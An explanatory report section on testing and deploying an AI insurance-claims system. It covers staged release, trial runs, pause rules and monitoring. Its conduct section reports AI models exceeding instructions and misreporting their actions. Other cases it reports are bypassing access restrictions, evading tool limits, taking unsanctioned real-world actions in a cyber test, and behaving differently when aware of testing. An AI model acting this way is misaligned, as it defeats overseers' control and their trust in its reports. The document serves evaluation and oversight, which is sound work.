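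The Act requires providers to test systems it classes as high-risk against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to the intended purpose. Providers must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. These rules take effect in stages. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not handling home insurance claims. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so an insurer that bought a document tool and began using it to price health insurance would have to meet these requirements itself.

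All three ideas limit the situations a good result applies to. The car's conditions are mostly physical, the FDA's context is a decision, and the EU's purpose depends on what the provider has told its customers. The insurer probably needs to specify all three: the types of claim, the decision the system contributes to, and what the supplier says the product is for. If any of them changes, the insurer should reconsider the readiness judgement, even if the model is the same.

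### Trial runs beside staff

A trial run can test things that the insurer's old claims can't. For four weeks, the system could receive every new claim and record a decision, while handlers decided the same claims without seeing the system's decisions. An insurer with 10,000 claims a year would collect about 770 claims this way. They would reflect the current mix of claims, including that month's blurry photographs and any errors in the live policy database. The system's mistakes wouldn't affect any claimants.

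Senior staff wouldn't have to review all 770. If the system gets 5% of cover decisions wrong and handlers get 2% wrong, the two can disagree on at most 7%, or about 54 claims. Reviewing those would show which was right in each case. The insurer should add a random sample of claims on which they agreed, because both may have missed the same exclusion.

A silent trial leaves out everything that happens after a decision. Claimants don't reply to the system's letters, handlers don't come to depend on its drafts, and dishonest claimants can't learn which photographs it accepts. To observe these effects, the insurer has to let the system do some real work.

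Staged release does this with a limited number of claims at a time. The insurer might begin with 200 small claims and have a handler approve every decision. It should choose the claims at random from those that qualify, because handlers would probably pick easy ones for the system. The insurer can then fairly compare costs, complaints and claimants' waiting times with those for the remaining small claims.

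Before starting, the insurer should also decide what would make it pause the release. Suppose it pauses at the second wrong refusal. If the true rate of wrong refusals is 2%, the chance of a pause within 200 claims is about 91%. If the rate is an acceptable 0.5%, the chance is still about 26%. A stricter rule would catch more bad systems but pause more good ones. The insurer can accept some false alarms at this stage, because a pause delays the release by a few weeks and a wrong refusal may leave a family without a kitchen.

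Some errors take a while to appear. If complaints usually arrive two months after a refusal, an insurer that expands the release every two weeks will have expanded it several times before it hears about the first mistakes. It should wait for the complaints before expanding further, or have senior staff review a sample of refusals straight away.

Monitoring has to continue after full release. Singapore AISI warns that a system's behaviour may change as its connections to other software, its users' habits and its surroundings change. It suggests reusing the pre-deployment tests to decide when to reassess the system. The insurer could rerun its test claims whenever the supplier updates the model and return to full review if any essential score falls.

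### Conduct as a separate condition

A system can be good at its tasks and still be unfit to deploy because of its conduct. Conduct here means whether it follows its instructions, stays within its permissions, stops when it should, and reports truthfully what it has done.

A developer may treat a model's conduct as a separate condition for deployment, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI dropped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026)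 reports that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done.

OpenAI confirmed that its newest model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The accounts of the model's behaviour come from press coverage of a Wall Street Journal story and don't include how often it misbehaved. Still, the case is fairly clear evidence that better task performance was not enough for release. A model that works for longer without help also has more opportunities to exceed its instructions before anybody notices.

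Ordinary task scores can even reward bad conduct. Suppose ten of the insurer's 100 test claims depend on a document that the system has no permission to open. One system stops and asks a handler, and scores 90%. Another guesses an access code, reads the document and scores 100%. If the insurer chose by score, it would choose the worse system. It should mark stopping as the correct result on those ten claims, and report any attempt to bypass the restriction separately from the average.

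Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real examples of this kind. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link shorteners to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier. But a claims system that behaved the same way could open another customer's file.

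A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5's ability to find protected data in a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. The rate of about one run in five is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would do this in office work. But the incident shows that a realistic test can itself cause harm, which is a reason for the insurer to test on a copy of its payments software.

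Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. An evaluator who only asked a system whether an action was acceptable could therefore get the right answer even if the system would take the action anyway.

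They recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good conduct is harder to interpret because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would once deployed.

A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses how Anthropic examined its models' internal workings during behavioural audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post argues that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, a buyer can't correct the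 test results for this effect.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a system never breaks a rule when it detects signs of a test, but otherwise breaks one on 10% of the occasions when it could. If it detects those signs in 95% of test items, it would break a rule on only 0.5% of all test items, and a 200-item test would have about a 37% chance of finding no violations. No evidence suggests that current models behave this selectively in office work, but the insurer couldn't rule it out from a clean result.

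Records from a trial run help, since real claims differ from test items. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to measure how an agent reached its result as well as the result, and to check whether its account of its actions matches what it did. The insurer could compare the system's file notes with the access logs. If the system noted that it checked the policy but the log shows it never opened it, the insurer has found a serious fault, even if the decision was right. Monitoring AI systems in use may get harder, though. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-deployment tests that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

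The insurer can also limit the harm from bad conduct. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the incidents on real websites. A claims system needs the policy database and the payments software, but it can do most of its work without the open web. The insurer could give it read-only access to policies, let it open only the file it is working on, and cap the amount it can pay without a signature. Some claims would then go back to a handler, such as those that require looking up the price of a discontinued boiler.
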